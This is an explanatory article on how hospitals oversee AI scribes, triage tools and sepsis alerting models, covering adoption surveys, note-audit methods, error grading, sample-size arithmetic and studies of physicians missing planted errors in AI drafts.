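# Clinical oversight of AI documentation and alerting tools in hospitals

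## What are these tools, and what has to be overseen?

Hospitals use several kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) software near the bedside, and three concern nurses and physicians most directly. An AI scribe, also sold as an ambient documentation assistant, records a clinical conversation or a clinician's spoken findings and drafts the documentation. A triage tool suggests how urgently staff should see a newly arrived patient. An alerting model computes a patient's risk of some event from the health record and notifies staff when the risk passes a set threshold. The event is often sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and can kill.

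Each of these tools produces output that a clinician acts on, corrects or ignores. Clinical oversight means finding out whether that output is good enough for clinicians to use, noticing when it no longer is, and deciding what the software may do before a person reviews its output.

### One patient, three tools

Suppose a 71-year-old woman comes into an emergency department with a fever, a cough and some confusion. A registered nurse asks what brought her in and measures her temperature, pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen level. The nurse then assigns an urgency level. Most American departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which level 1 is for patients who need life-saving treatment at once and level 5 is for those who need little beyond an examination.

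A triage tool uses the same information. It takes the patient's complaint, age and vital signs, often with past diagnoses from the chart, and applies a formula that its developers fitted to earlier visits where they knew whether the patient went to intensive care, to a ward or home. The formula estimates how likely the patient is to become critically ill, and the software converts that estimate into a suggested triage level. If the nurse had thought of level 3 and the screen shows the more urgent level 2, the nurse has to decide, while other people wait, whether to move the patient up the queue.

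In the treatment room, a physician asks whether the patient agrees to a recording. Three pieces of software then run in sequence (Ekstrom, 2026, *Beyond Time Saved*). Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript, speaker diarization labels who said each line, and a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) condenses the transcript into a note with the usual headings. The note appears as a draft in the electronic health record (EHR), the computer system that holds patients' charts. The clinician's job is to review, edit and sign the draft, according to Cleveland Clinic's rollout report, *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*. Signing makes it part of the legal medical record.

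These products do not generate their own diagnoses or treatment recommendations, according to Wolfe and Welsh (2026) in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. If the draft has "start antibiotics" under the plan, the physician should have said so aloud. Some products process speech during the visit and others afterwards. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on the risks of AI scribes, notes that standalone products require the clinician to transfer the text into the EHR by hand. This can leave the hospital with a poorer record of what the software wrote and what the clinician changed.

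The hospital admits her to a ward with pneumonia, where an alerting model regularly estimates her risk of sepsis. It uses the age, vital signs, laboratory results and sometimes medicines and nursing entries in her chart. Its developers fitted it to the charts of earlier patients, some of whom developed sepsis, so it weights each value by how strongly it was associated with sepsis in those patients. Suppose her estimated risk is 4% at six in the evening, and a faster pulse and a worrying blood test raise it to 13% by nine. If the hospital has set the alert threshold at 10%, the software sends a message to the nurse's phone or puts a banner on the chart. It would not do so if the threshold were 15%. After an alert, the nurse checks on her and calls the physician, who may order blood cultures and antibiotics.

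Missed patients make an alerting model harder to supervise than a scribe. A physician can read every draft note before it enters the record, but staff see alerts only for patients above the threshold. On the screen, a patient the model missed looks the same as one who needed no alert. Someone has to look for the missed patients later, usually by chart review, in which a trained person reads the record to decide what happened.

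### What counts as an error

A scribe's errors include omissions and hallucinations. An omission is a clinically relevant fact in the source record that is missing from the AI's text. For example, a patient mentions that penicillin once gave her a rash, but the draft lists no allergy. A hallucination is a statement in the AI's text that nothing in the source record supports, such as "no leg swelling" when nobody mentioned her legs.

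"Source record" means whatever a checker compares the draft against, whether the recording, the transcript or the existing chart. The choice matters because if the physician did look at her legs without saying so, the sentence is true but still counts as a hallucination against the recording. Ekstrom adds some plausible failures that don't fit clearly into either category, such as a problem list that has grown too long or a remark credited to the wrong speaker. If the daughter at the bedside describes her own chest pain and the note attributes it to the mother, the next physician starts from the wrong set of possible diagnoses. Staff later use notes for handoffs, billing codes and decisions about continuing care, so an error missed at sign-off can affect any of these.

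The basic measures for alerting models are simple arithmetic on patient counts. For example, a model might flag 120 of 1,000 ward patients, including 30 of the 50 who develop sepsis.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags: 30 of 50, or 60%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that concern a patient who has or develops the condition: 30 of 120, or 25%. Nurses answer three false alerts for every true one.

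Now suppose the hospital lowers the threshold, and the same model flags 250 patients and catches 40 of the 50 with sepsis. Sensitivity rises to 80% and PPV falls to 16%. The hospital finds ten more patients with sepsis, but its nurses receive 120 more false alerts. Choosing a threshold is therefore partly a decision about staff time and can't be made from statistics alone.

PPV also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a hospital uses the model, at its original threshold, in a unit where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis. If it still catches 60% of them and wrongly flags the same share of everyone else, it produces 6 true alerts and about 94 false ones, a PPV of 6%. The PPV at one hospital is therefore a poor guide to the PPV at another, even when the software is the same.

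Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. If the model gives 100 patients a 20% risk each, about 20 should have the event. If only 5 do, the model overstates the risk fourfold. It may still rank patients in the right order, which is enough for deciding whom to visit first, but a nurse who reads "20%" on the screen will overestimate the danger. The same measures work for triage tools, where sensitivity could be the share of critically ill arrivals whom the tool places in the two most urgent levels.

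### How many hospitals, physicians and nurses use them

The best American counts come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey of hospital information technology. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed the 2025 answers of 2,203 hospitals and weighted them to represent the country. They found that 81% of hospitals used AI, 77% used generative AI, which writes new text, and 69% used predictive AI. AI scribes were the most common of the 16 uses on the questionnaire, at 73% of hospitals, followed by models that predict inpatients' course or risks, such as sepsis or falls, at 70%. The survey has no separate count of emergency triage tools because triage was not on the questionnaire, though some hospitals may have reported theirs under "clinical decision support" (54%).

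Comparisons with earlier years need care. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI integrated with the EHR in 2024, compared with 57% in the 2025 data. It is unlikely that so many hospitals switched their models off within a year. The 2025 questionnaire asked separately about tools inside and outside the EHR, and the analysts counted "don't know" answers as non-use, whereas the 2024 analysis had dropped them. These two changes probably explain much of the gap. Generative AI use has grown from the 32% that Richwine and colleagues cite for 2024, and that growth is far too large to be explained by such changes.

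A hospital that has an AI scribe does not necessarily use it for most patients. Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, found that 62.6% of the 2,784 hospitals using Epic, the largest American EHR vendor, had adopted one by June 2025. They counted a hospital as an adopter if its parent health system had a scribe or was still installing one. Wolfe and Welsh report a study of one academic emergency department where physicians used the scribe in 976 of 8,740 eligible visits (11.2%), and a tenth of the users accounted for about 70% of those visits. By contrast, *Beyond human ears* cites a health system where more than 7,000 physicians used scribes in over 2.5 million encounters within 14 months.

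Hospitals mostly buy these tools. Richwine and colleagues found that among hospitals with generative AI, 85% had some from an outside company, 61% had some from their EHR vendor and 29% had built some themselves. For predictive AI, the EHR vendor was the most common source, at 74%. Small, remote "critical access" hospitals were less likely than others to use predictive AI, after adjustment for other characteristics, but not significantly less likely to use generative AI. Hospitals that may have few people to test AI scribes are therefore adopting them.

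The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) is the largest recent American source on physicians' use of AI, with 1,692 respondents in January and February 2026. It reports that 81% use AI professionally, but this includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered; 72% named at least one use. Only 28% used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. Doximity, which runs an online network for physicians, found that 29% were using voice-based documentation in January 2026.

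Estimates of how many nurses use AI come from commercial surveys and vary widely. Incredible Health's *2026 State of Nursing Report* (2026), from a hiring company, found that 44% of nurses use AI at work, up from 15% a year earlier. TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest* reports an Elsevier survey across 118 countries, which found that 41% of nurses and 57% of physicians use AI. In McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, more than three quarters of the American nurses surveyed said that they use AI in daily work, about a tenth of them heavily.

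Question wording may explain much of this. A nurse who answers sepsis alerts all night might not think of that as "using AI". When Black Book Research asked about specific tools in August 2026, 66% of nurses said they used predictive risk alerts and 51% said they used ambient documentation, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. The poll had only 202 respondents, so those percentages are rough.

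Other countries may be at quite different stages. In the United Kingdom, 14% of the 1,003 general practitioners surveyed in *Ambient AI in primary care* were using an AI scribe in August 2025, but a figure for family practice is little guide to use in British hospitals.

### Who oversees, and what the work consists of

Registered nurses (RNs) assess patients, give medicines, watch for changes and, in emergency departments, usually do triage. They are often the first to receive an alert. Physicians diagnose, order tests and treatment, and sign their own notes. Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with graduate training who also diagnose and prescribe. Physician assistants do similar work, with less medical training than physicians. State law determines how independently nurse practitioners and physician assistants may practise. Any of these clinicians can receive a note or an alert, but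 they differ in what they may lawfully do about it.

Informatics staff, some of them nurses or physicians by training, connect the software to the EHR, set thresholds and pull the data for audits. An AI governance committee, typically a mix of clinicians, managers and technical staff, decides which tools the hospital adopts and on what conditions. In 2024, 66% of hospitals with predictive AI told the American Hospital Association that a dedicated committee or task force was accountable for evaluating it. Department leaders were named by 60%, and IT staff were named least often, at 41%. Chang and colleagues also found that 74% named more than one accountable body. Several groups may catch more problems than one, but each can also assume that another is checking.

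Their work consists of three tasks, the first of which is testing tools before use. For a scribe, that means comparing drafts with recordings or transcripts. For an alerting model, it can mean a silent trial, in which the model runs on live patients but staff don't see its output, so the hospital can count hits and misses without affecting care. Of the hospitals with predictive AI in 2024, 82% said they had evaluated models for accuracy and 74% for bias, while 71% and 57%, respectively, said they had done so for all or most of their models.

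After testing, hospitals have to monitor a tool in use, because its performance can get worse when the patients change, a laboratory replaces its equipment or a vendor updates the software. Drift is the general name for such a shift in a model's inputs, in the outcome or in the relation between them. About 79% of hospitals reported evaluating or monitoring predictive models after go-live, and 58% reported doing so for all or most of their models. Another 18% did not know whether their hospital did this, even though the survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology. These figures are self-reported and do not measure how good the checks were. They cover only predictive models, not scribes.

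The remaining task is to limit what the tools can do on their own. A hospital can let a scribe draft a plan but not place the order. It can let a sepsis alert open a list of suggested tests that stays inactive until a physician signs it, or hold back a triage level until the nurse confirms it. Chang and colleagues give no figures on how many hospitals have such rules. The rules matter most when the clinician is busy, because requiring confirmation protects the patient only if the clinician has enough time and information to disagree.

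## How is an AI-drafted note checked against its source?

To test an AI scribe, a hospital takes a sample of its drafts, compares each draft with a record of the same visit and counts the differences. Somebody has to decide which record to use, how many notes to read, what counts as an error, how serious each error is and who settles disagreements. The published audits differ so much in these choices that their error rates are hard to compare.

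### Choosing the source record

Suppose the 71-year-old patient with pneumonia told the physician that she takes 50 mg of metoprolol, a heart drug, twice a day, but her chart has a pharmacy entry for 25 mg twice a day. A draft that lists 50 mg matches the transcript, yet a colleague who orders her medicines from the note may double her dose. An auditor who has only the transcript will miss the problem, and one who has only the chart may blame the software for the patient's mistake.

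The transcript is the right source for checking what people said, but the chart is better for checking whether it is true. The chart can also be wrong. Another clinic may have raised the patient's dose last week, for example, so a mismatch between the note and the chart is a reason to ask the patient or the pharmacy, not proof of an error.

Software usually produces the transcript too. If speech recognition mistakes one drug name for another, the transcript and the note will agree, and only someone who listens to the recording will notice. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on three commercial scribes, describes a note in which Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, became cetirizine, an allergy drug. The researchers could catch this error because their transcript did not come from the scribe under test.

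A hospital may delete the recording of a visit before auditors can check the note against it. According to ABC15's *VA tests AI program at Prescott clinic*, scribe pilots at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) typically kept audio for no more than 30 days. An audit that began in the third month of such a pilot would have no recordings from the first month. Auditors also need the draft from before the clinician edited it, which a hospital may not have if its staff paste the text into the EHR by hand.

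Some facts, such as a swollen ankle that the physician sees but does not mention, appear in neither the recording nor the chart. Maxim Topaz, who researches nursing and data science at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner, a trade journal, that scribe notes systematically underrepresent such findings. Only the clinician can point out the omission, which is one reason to have clinicians rate the AI drafts of their own notes.

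*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in the summer of 2024 at UC Davis Health, a university health system in California. In the pilot, 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe and rated 356 of them (4.7%) in a short online survey. They reported omissions in 64 of the rated notes (18%) and hallucinations in 41 (11.5%). They also found "accidental inclusions" in 33 (9.3%), meaning real remarks from the visit that the draft included by mistake or credited to the wrong person. Four notes (1.1%) raised a concern about bias. In 19 notes (5.3%), at least one error posed a potentially serious or imminent risk of harm if nobody corrected it.

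The physicians judged notes of their own visits, without the transcript, a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. Memory is a weak source for checking a note. Biro (2025) points out in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* that a physician can recognise a false statement on the screen but has to recall a detail that was left out. After seeing ten more patients, the physician may have forgotten that detail. A physician who forgets having mentioned a side effect may also mistake a correct sentence for a hallucination.

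This suggests that the scribe omitted things from more than 18% of notes, but the survey's wording could have raised the figure. Physicians reported whether the draft lacked information they would have included when writing the note without AI. That includes findings nobody said aloud, which a transcript audit would not count as omissions. The 18% is therefore best read as the share of drafts that physicians found incomplete, not the share in which the software left out something that was said.

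The method is fast enough to use during an ordinary clinic day, since physicians needed a median of 38 seconds to fill in the survey. Reading a full transcript after every visit would take too long.

### How many notes to read

A different set of 356 notes from the same pilot would have produced a somewhat different number of serious errors. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. With p for the observed share (19/356, or 0.053), n for the number of notes and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson formula, a standard choice for small percentages, gives the limits

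(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 19 of 356 rated notes, the 95% confidence limits are about 3.4% and 8.2%. If those notes were typical of all 7,545, the pilot produced between 260 and 620 drafts with a potentially serious error, which is more than a twofold range even with several hundred notes rated.

A small audit may find no serious errors even when the AI tool makes them. If 3% of notes had a serious error, a hospital that checked 100 notes would still have about a 4.8% chance of finding none (0.97^100), so finding none is compatible with a rate near 3%. Dividing three by the number of notes checked gives roughly the highest error rate compatible with that result. To argue that the rate is below 1%, a hospital needs about 300 notes without a serious error.

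Both calculations assume that the notes are independent of each other and that auditors picked them at random. Neither assumption held at UC Davis. Each physician rated a median of 11 notes, and a harsh grader will be harsh on all of them, so the real uncertainty is wider than 3.4% to 8.2%. The physicians had volunteered as early adopters, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested. If they skipped the survey on their busiest days, when drafts might be worst, the sample would lack notes from those days. More such ratings would narrow the interval without removing this bias. A hospital can avoid much of the bias by having a computer choose the visits at random.

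The mix of visits also affects the error rate an audit finds. In the four sets of consultations Fox and colleagues used, the share of notes with at least one confirmed error ranged from 13.5% to 43.4%. A hospital that audits only quiet clinic rooms will learn little about its emergency department. It can sample each setting separately, but each sample then needs enough notes to support its own conclusion.

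### Sorting errors and grading their severity

Auditors need classes of error because different errors have different causes and remedies. Biro's study at MedStar Health, a health system based in the Washington area, used four classes that later audits have adopted:

- **Omission:** for example, one draft described an ear examination without saying which ear.
- **Addition:** the draft contains something inappropriate or irrelevant that the software added. One draft mentioned a drug for flare-ups, although the patient had not spoken of any flare-ups for some time.
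- **Wrong output:** the draft gets something wrong, for example by linking an imaging dye to the wrong test.
- **Irrelevant or misplaced text:** the statement is correct but does not belong there. One draft dwelt on steroid injections that had no bearing on the visit.

The MedStar researchers started from recordings of 11 real outpatient visits, which a senior physician edited into scripts. A researcher read the patient's part and a medical resident (a physician in specialty training) read the physician's part while one of two commercial scribes listened. Two residents read each script for each product, which gave 44 drafts. The residents then checked the drafts and found 127 errors in 31 of them (70%), an average of 2.9 per draft across all 44.

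The two products made almost the same number of errors, 66 and 61. Omissions made up 83% of the first product's errors and 54% of the second's, while irrelevant or misplaced text made up 6% and 25%. A hospital that compared only totals would have missed these differences. The residents had an advantage over practising clinicians because they had just read the whole conversation aloud. However, a tidy script read by two people is easier for software to process than a conversation in an emergency room where a relative interrupts.

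Some errors don't fit the usual classes. Fox and colleagues report a consultation in which the clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately changed to a wrist brace. The draft recorded the thumb splint as applied. The software had not made up the splint, since the clinician had mentioned it, but the patient never received one. An auditor who only searched the transcript for "splint" would miss the error.

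A vendor that counts hallucinations per sentence and a hospital that counts affected notes may report very different rates for the same software. Fox and colleagues cite a study by researchers with ties to a vendor, in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences. If every note has 30 sentences and each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 36% of notes will have at least one (1 − 0.9853³⁰). The true share would be lower if hallucinations cluster in a few notes.

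After sorting the errors, auditors grade how much each could harm a patient. The UC Davis survey used a scale from 0, for negligible risk, to 5, for potentially serious and imminent harm. Calling an electrocardiogram an echocardiogram was graded 2. A false statement that the patient had diabetes and an improper medication dose in the plan were each graded 4. Hallucinations were rarer than omissions but about twice as likely to be serious. Of the 41 notes with a hallucination, 9 (22%) had one that the physician graded 4 or 5, compared with 7 of the 64 notes with an omission (11%), although these numbers are small.

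The grades depended on each physician's judgement. One physician gave a 2 to a draft that listed a spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's own, and a draft that wrongly listed methadone among a patient's drugs got a 3. The difference may be justified, since methadone is dangerous in combination with many other drugs, but nobody checked whether another physician would have graded the two errors the same way.

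Fox and colleagues graded errors using a written rule with three grades. An error is "critical" if it would plausibly change clinical action or safety, "supporting" if it makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and "peripheral" if it has no plausible consequence. A physician who graded 20 test items without seeing the existing grades matched them exactly on 70% and was never more than one grade away. Having fewer grades makes agreement easier, but it puts a wrong appointment date and a missed drug allergy in the same class if both could change what staff do.

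### What a second reader adds

A single reader will miss errors and will have habits of judgement. A second reader can reduce both problems, but only by both searching for errors and classifying them. At MedStar, two reviewers independently classified each error that the residents had found, then discussed the cases on which they disagreed. This made the classification more reliable, but it could not recover errors that the residents had overlooked, because the reviewers did not search for more.

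In a more demanding design, the second reader checks the whole note against its source without seeing the first reader's marks. Comparing the two readers' results also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reader finds 8 errors in a batch of notes, the second finds 6, and 4 of these are the same. The second reader caught half of the first reader's errors (4 of 8), so the second reader's 6 errors are probably about half of the total, or about 12. Together the readers found 10, so both missed about 2. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find, as omissions tend to be.

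When the readers disagree, a third clinician can decide by a written rule. The clinician who saw the patient has a stake in the result, so it is better for them to supply facts missing from the recording, such as what the patient's ankle looked like, than to settle the disagreement.

An adjudicator's decision about a flagged error may be wrong. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Clinicians can usually agree on what a transcript contains, but they find it harder to agree on whether a note needed to mention a supplement, or whether "probably viral" in the conversation justified writing "viral infection" in the note.

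### How the reviewer's instructions change the result

The three-product audit by Fox and colleagues is the best evidence on how much such judgements matter. Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI software, so they have a commercial interest in persuading hospitals that evaluation is difficult and important. They say the measurement involved none of Composo's products, and they published their instructions and all 618 confirmed errors. But they withheld the three products' names and the full text of the notes, so nobody else can read the original drafts.

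The audit used 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were British primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Two products received audio, and a third received the transcript and wrote two versions of each note. This gave 565 notes, most from August 2026 and the rest from June.

AI models did most of the checking. A large language model searched every note 12 times, usually for one particular kind of error each time, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of these candidates as important enough to pursue. For each one, two models from different companies then read the whole note and transcript, with instructions to reject the candidate for any defensible reason. A third model decided when they disagreed. This left 618 candidates in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes (95% interval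 27.0% to 35.6%). Many of the 618 are repeats, because different searches could find the same error, and an estimated 265 or so are distinct.

The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. One clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol four times a day, and the draft gave half that dose. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the draft recorded an aspirin allergy. If the patient were having a heart attack, staff might withhold a drug that could save their life. In ten consultations where the transcript showed that nobody had examined the patient, the drafts presented the patient's own account as examination findings. One product often left out the diagnosis the clinician had given the patient, but the other two rarely or never made that kind of error.

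The scribes had no access to patient records, which probably made the results worse than they would be in a hospital. The second-largest group of errors was invented names and sexes. When one patient's name was inaudible, the scribe recorded it as "Gemzar", the brand name of a cancer drug. A scribe connected to the EHR would normally get the name from the chart. Excluding invented identities and calendar dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%. The rate for connected scribes could be higher or lower, because a chart could prevent other errors or introduce new ones, for example through an outdated medication list.

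Two clinicians checked samples of the candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had accepted. One, an author of the audit, upheld 20 of 21 accepted errors, and the other, who had no part in the study, upheld 12 of 12. They also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they were given, which the models had first rated important, to be genuine errors. Either the models were stricter than practising clinicians, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever somebody flags. Because the clinicians upheld 45 of 46 items, the samples don't show which explanation is correct.

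The researchers also tested the audit's method. For 115 of the notes, containing 1,295 candidate errors, they had the same model review the same evidence under a different instruction. Under the strict instruction, the model was to reject a candidate error whenever rejection was defensible or the model was in doubt. Under the lenient one, it was to keep any candidate error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

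| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter model alone | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Milder model alone | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third for disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model alone | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The notes and the candidates were identical in all four rows. Changing only the instruction raised the share of confirmed candidates from 9.3% to 79.0%. Adding a second model and a tiebreaker changed that share by one percentage point. Replacing the stricter model with the milder one, under the same strict instruction, doubled the share of notes with an error. In the full audit, that share ranged from 21.3% to 42.3% across the three products, so the instruction affected the results more than the product did.

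Strict and lenient reviewers can reach different verdicts on misplaced text. If a draft puts a correct fact under the wrong heading, a strict reviewer can defend it because the fact is in the note, while a lenient reviewer would want it moved. The model confirmed 88.5% of these candidate errors under the lenient instruction, while the strict panel confirmed 4.3%. Neither verdict is a mistake, and no outside standard determines which of the two overall rates is correct.

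Strictness also affects which errors seem most common. Omissions were only 23.1% of the confirmed errors in this audit, far below the 54% and 83% at MedStar. The models confirmed 24.6% of candidate fabrications but only 6.1% of candidate omissions. Proving that a note should have contained a particular fact is much harder than verifying that a word is absent from a transcript. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the models rejected 10 because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A nurse who finds an allergy only in the fourth paragraph of the history, and not in the allergy list, might count that as an omission.

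The results are closer when counted per note, with omissions affecting 15.4% of notes in this audit and 18% at UC Davis. The methods differ so much that this agreement may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the audits seem to conflict partly because some figures are percentages of errors and others are percentages of notes.

A hospital can learn little from an error rate without the instructions that produced it. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor that advertised capturing 90.2% of information and counted only major or critical gaps as defects. They also note that NHS England requires organisations to obtain the supplier's error rate before adopting a scribe, but that there is no common standard for calculating it. A hospital that compares two products should have the same people check both under the same written rule. If it repeats the audit a year later under a new rule, it won't know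 whether a different result comes from the software or the rule.

Automated checking is cheap enough to repeat: finding and reviewing the errors in 565 notes cost about $530 in model fees. However, it requires sending complete transcripts to outside companies, so a hospital needs data agreements with them, and clinicians need to check the models' findings. The cost also doesn't indicate how well such LLM judges work on everyday notes.

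### Scoring the whole note

Some studies rate a note's overall quality instead of counting its errors. The most common scale is the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9. A rater scores the note from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities, for a maximum of 45: whether it is up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised (it draws the facts together into an assessment) and internally consistent. Researchers often change the list for AI notes, so totals from different studies may not be on the same scale.

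The scale can detect problems that an error count misses, such as a note that contains only true statements but makes the reason for the visit hard to find among two pages of small talk. However, a note can score well and still contain a dangerous error. A draft that is clear, complete and well organised but includes an invented aspirin allergy may lose two or three points for accuracy and still score above 40. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, describes a small study in which notes by ChatGPT scored 35.9, compared with 30.4 for typed notes and 31.6 for dictated ones. Yet 4 of the 11 ChatGPT notes contained made-up elements.

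Ashok Reddy and colleagues published the largest comparison on this scale, from the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. The study involved 11 AI scribes, 18 human note-takers and 30 raters who did not know who had produced each note, according to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes, New Study Finds*. The human note-takers included physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

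The researchers recorded five simulated primary care visits with trained actors as patients. The scribes and clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings. Six raters scored each note, according to the journal digest NEJM Clinician. They used a version of the PDQI-9 that rates ten qualities, including freedom from hallucination and from bias, for a maximum score of 50.

Human notes scored higher in all five cases. The widest gap was in a visit for acute low back pain with background noise, where human notes averaged 43.8 points and AI notes 20.3. The averages were 42.2 and 34.8 in a chest pain case where both people wore masks, and 38.4 and 32.8 in a nurse care manager's visit with a heart failure patient. The differences were not statistically significant in the other two cases, which involved accented speech, but with only three human notes per case, the study could easily have missed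 a moderate difference. When the researchers pooled the cases, AI notes scored lower on all ten qualities, with the largest gaps in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, according to EMJ.

These results are a reason for caution in noisy rooms, which are common in hospitals. They are weaker evidence about which notes are better in daily practice, because the human note-takers worked from recordings and had no patients waiting. A smaller comparison, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, used 18 pairs of outpatient notes, one by the clinician and one by the scribe for the same appointment. The AI notes scored slightly higher overall (37.06 out of 40, compared with 34.6), mainly because raters found them more thorough and better organised, but the clinicians' notes scored slightly higher for accuracy. Clinicians may write fuller notes than usual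 when they know the notes will be judged, but 18 pairs are too few to tell.

The scale itself is also a problem because raters can disagree when using it. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two raters applied the PDQI-9 to each of 220 emergency department notes. The correlation between their scores was 0.07, which means the scores were almost unrelated (a perfect correlation is 1). In another study, agreement between raters changed when a three-point scale replaced a five-point one.

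Averaging several raters' scores improves reliability, but the result can still be poor. A standard formula for the reliability of an average is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of raters and r is the correlation between two of them. With six raters and a correlation of 0.07, the reliability is only 0.31. The VHA raters may have agreed more than this, because the notes they read differed more in quality and large differences are easier to agree on. The 23.5-point gap in the back pain case is far too wide to be explained by differences among raters, but the 5.6-point gap in the heart failure case calls for more caution.

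Comparisons with human notes are still useful because clinicians make errors too. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, compared physicians' notes with drafts by an AI scribe from Suki, a company with which all of the authors had ties. Fox and colleagues cite the result as hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The physicians' rate seems high, and may partly reflect a reviewer who counted findings that were true but unspoken. Without the physicians' notes, readers of the study could not have noticed this. A hospital can make the same comparison on a small scale by mixing some clinician-written notes into its audit without telling reviewers which they are.

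## Does the clinician who signs catch the errors, and what else can?

Vendors and hospitals usually answer concerns about scribe errors by saying that a clinician reviews every note before signing it. Review protects patients only if the clinician reads the draft, notices the error and corrects it. The audits described so far counted errors in drafts, but the risk to patients depends on how many remain after review. If 5% of drafts contain a potentially serious error and clinicians correct four out of five of them, 1% of signed notes still have one. If clinicians correct only one in three, about 3.3% do.

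### A test with planted errors

Biro and colleagues tested this kind of review in a simulation that *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2025. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician worked through 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, edited the replies where necessary and "sent" them. The test therefore concerned messages, not clinical notes. Four of the drafts contained a planted error, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

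- One had a typo in the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of 20 physicians missed each of four errors in AI-drafted replies, and that the average physician missed about two thirds of them. Only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the erroneous drafts unedited, and only five noticed the error in the ketoacidosis reply. Yet in a survey after the task, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

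These figures also show that some physicians edited a draft and still left the error in it, so an edit does not prove that the draft was checked. At least 65% missed each error, but no more than 45% sent the draft unedited, so at least a fifth must have changed something else.

It is unclear whether physicians would catch more or fewer errors in notes than in replies. A reply is short, and the physician can see the patient's message next to it, which should make errors easier to find than in a two-page note. But the physicians in this study had never met the patients, who were fictitious, whereas a physician signing a note has just spoken with the patient. The sample was also only 20 physicians, so the 95% confidence interval around the 65% miss rate is wide, from about 43% to 82%.

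The simulation also differed from practice because the physicians had to deal with every draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots of AI-drafted replies used few of the drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed edits before sending. Clinicians who can ignore a poor draft may let fewer errors through. The simulation is good evidence that practising physicians can miss dangerous errors in a text they have just reviewed, but it can't be used to estimate how often clinicians miss errors in notes written by AI scribes.

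Results for human review of older documentation software are more encouraging. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of scribe technology, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition transcribes speech word by word, so its mistakes often produce sentences that make no sense. AI scribes use large language models, which write fluent sentences even when the content is wrong, so reviewers may miss more of the errors in scribe notes.

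Careful review also takes time. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in a simulation took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. At that rate, a physician who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing.

### Why reviewers miss errors

As Biro noted in the MedStar audit, a physician only has to recognise a false statement as wrong, but to notice an omission they have to recall the missing information, which is usually harder. O'Kane and colleagues also conclude that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify.

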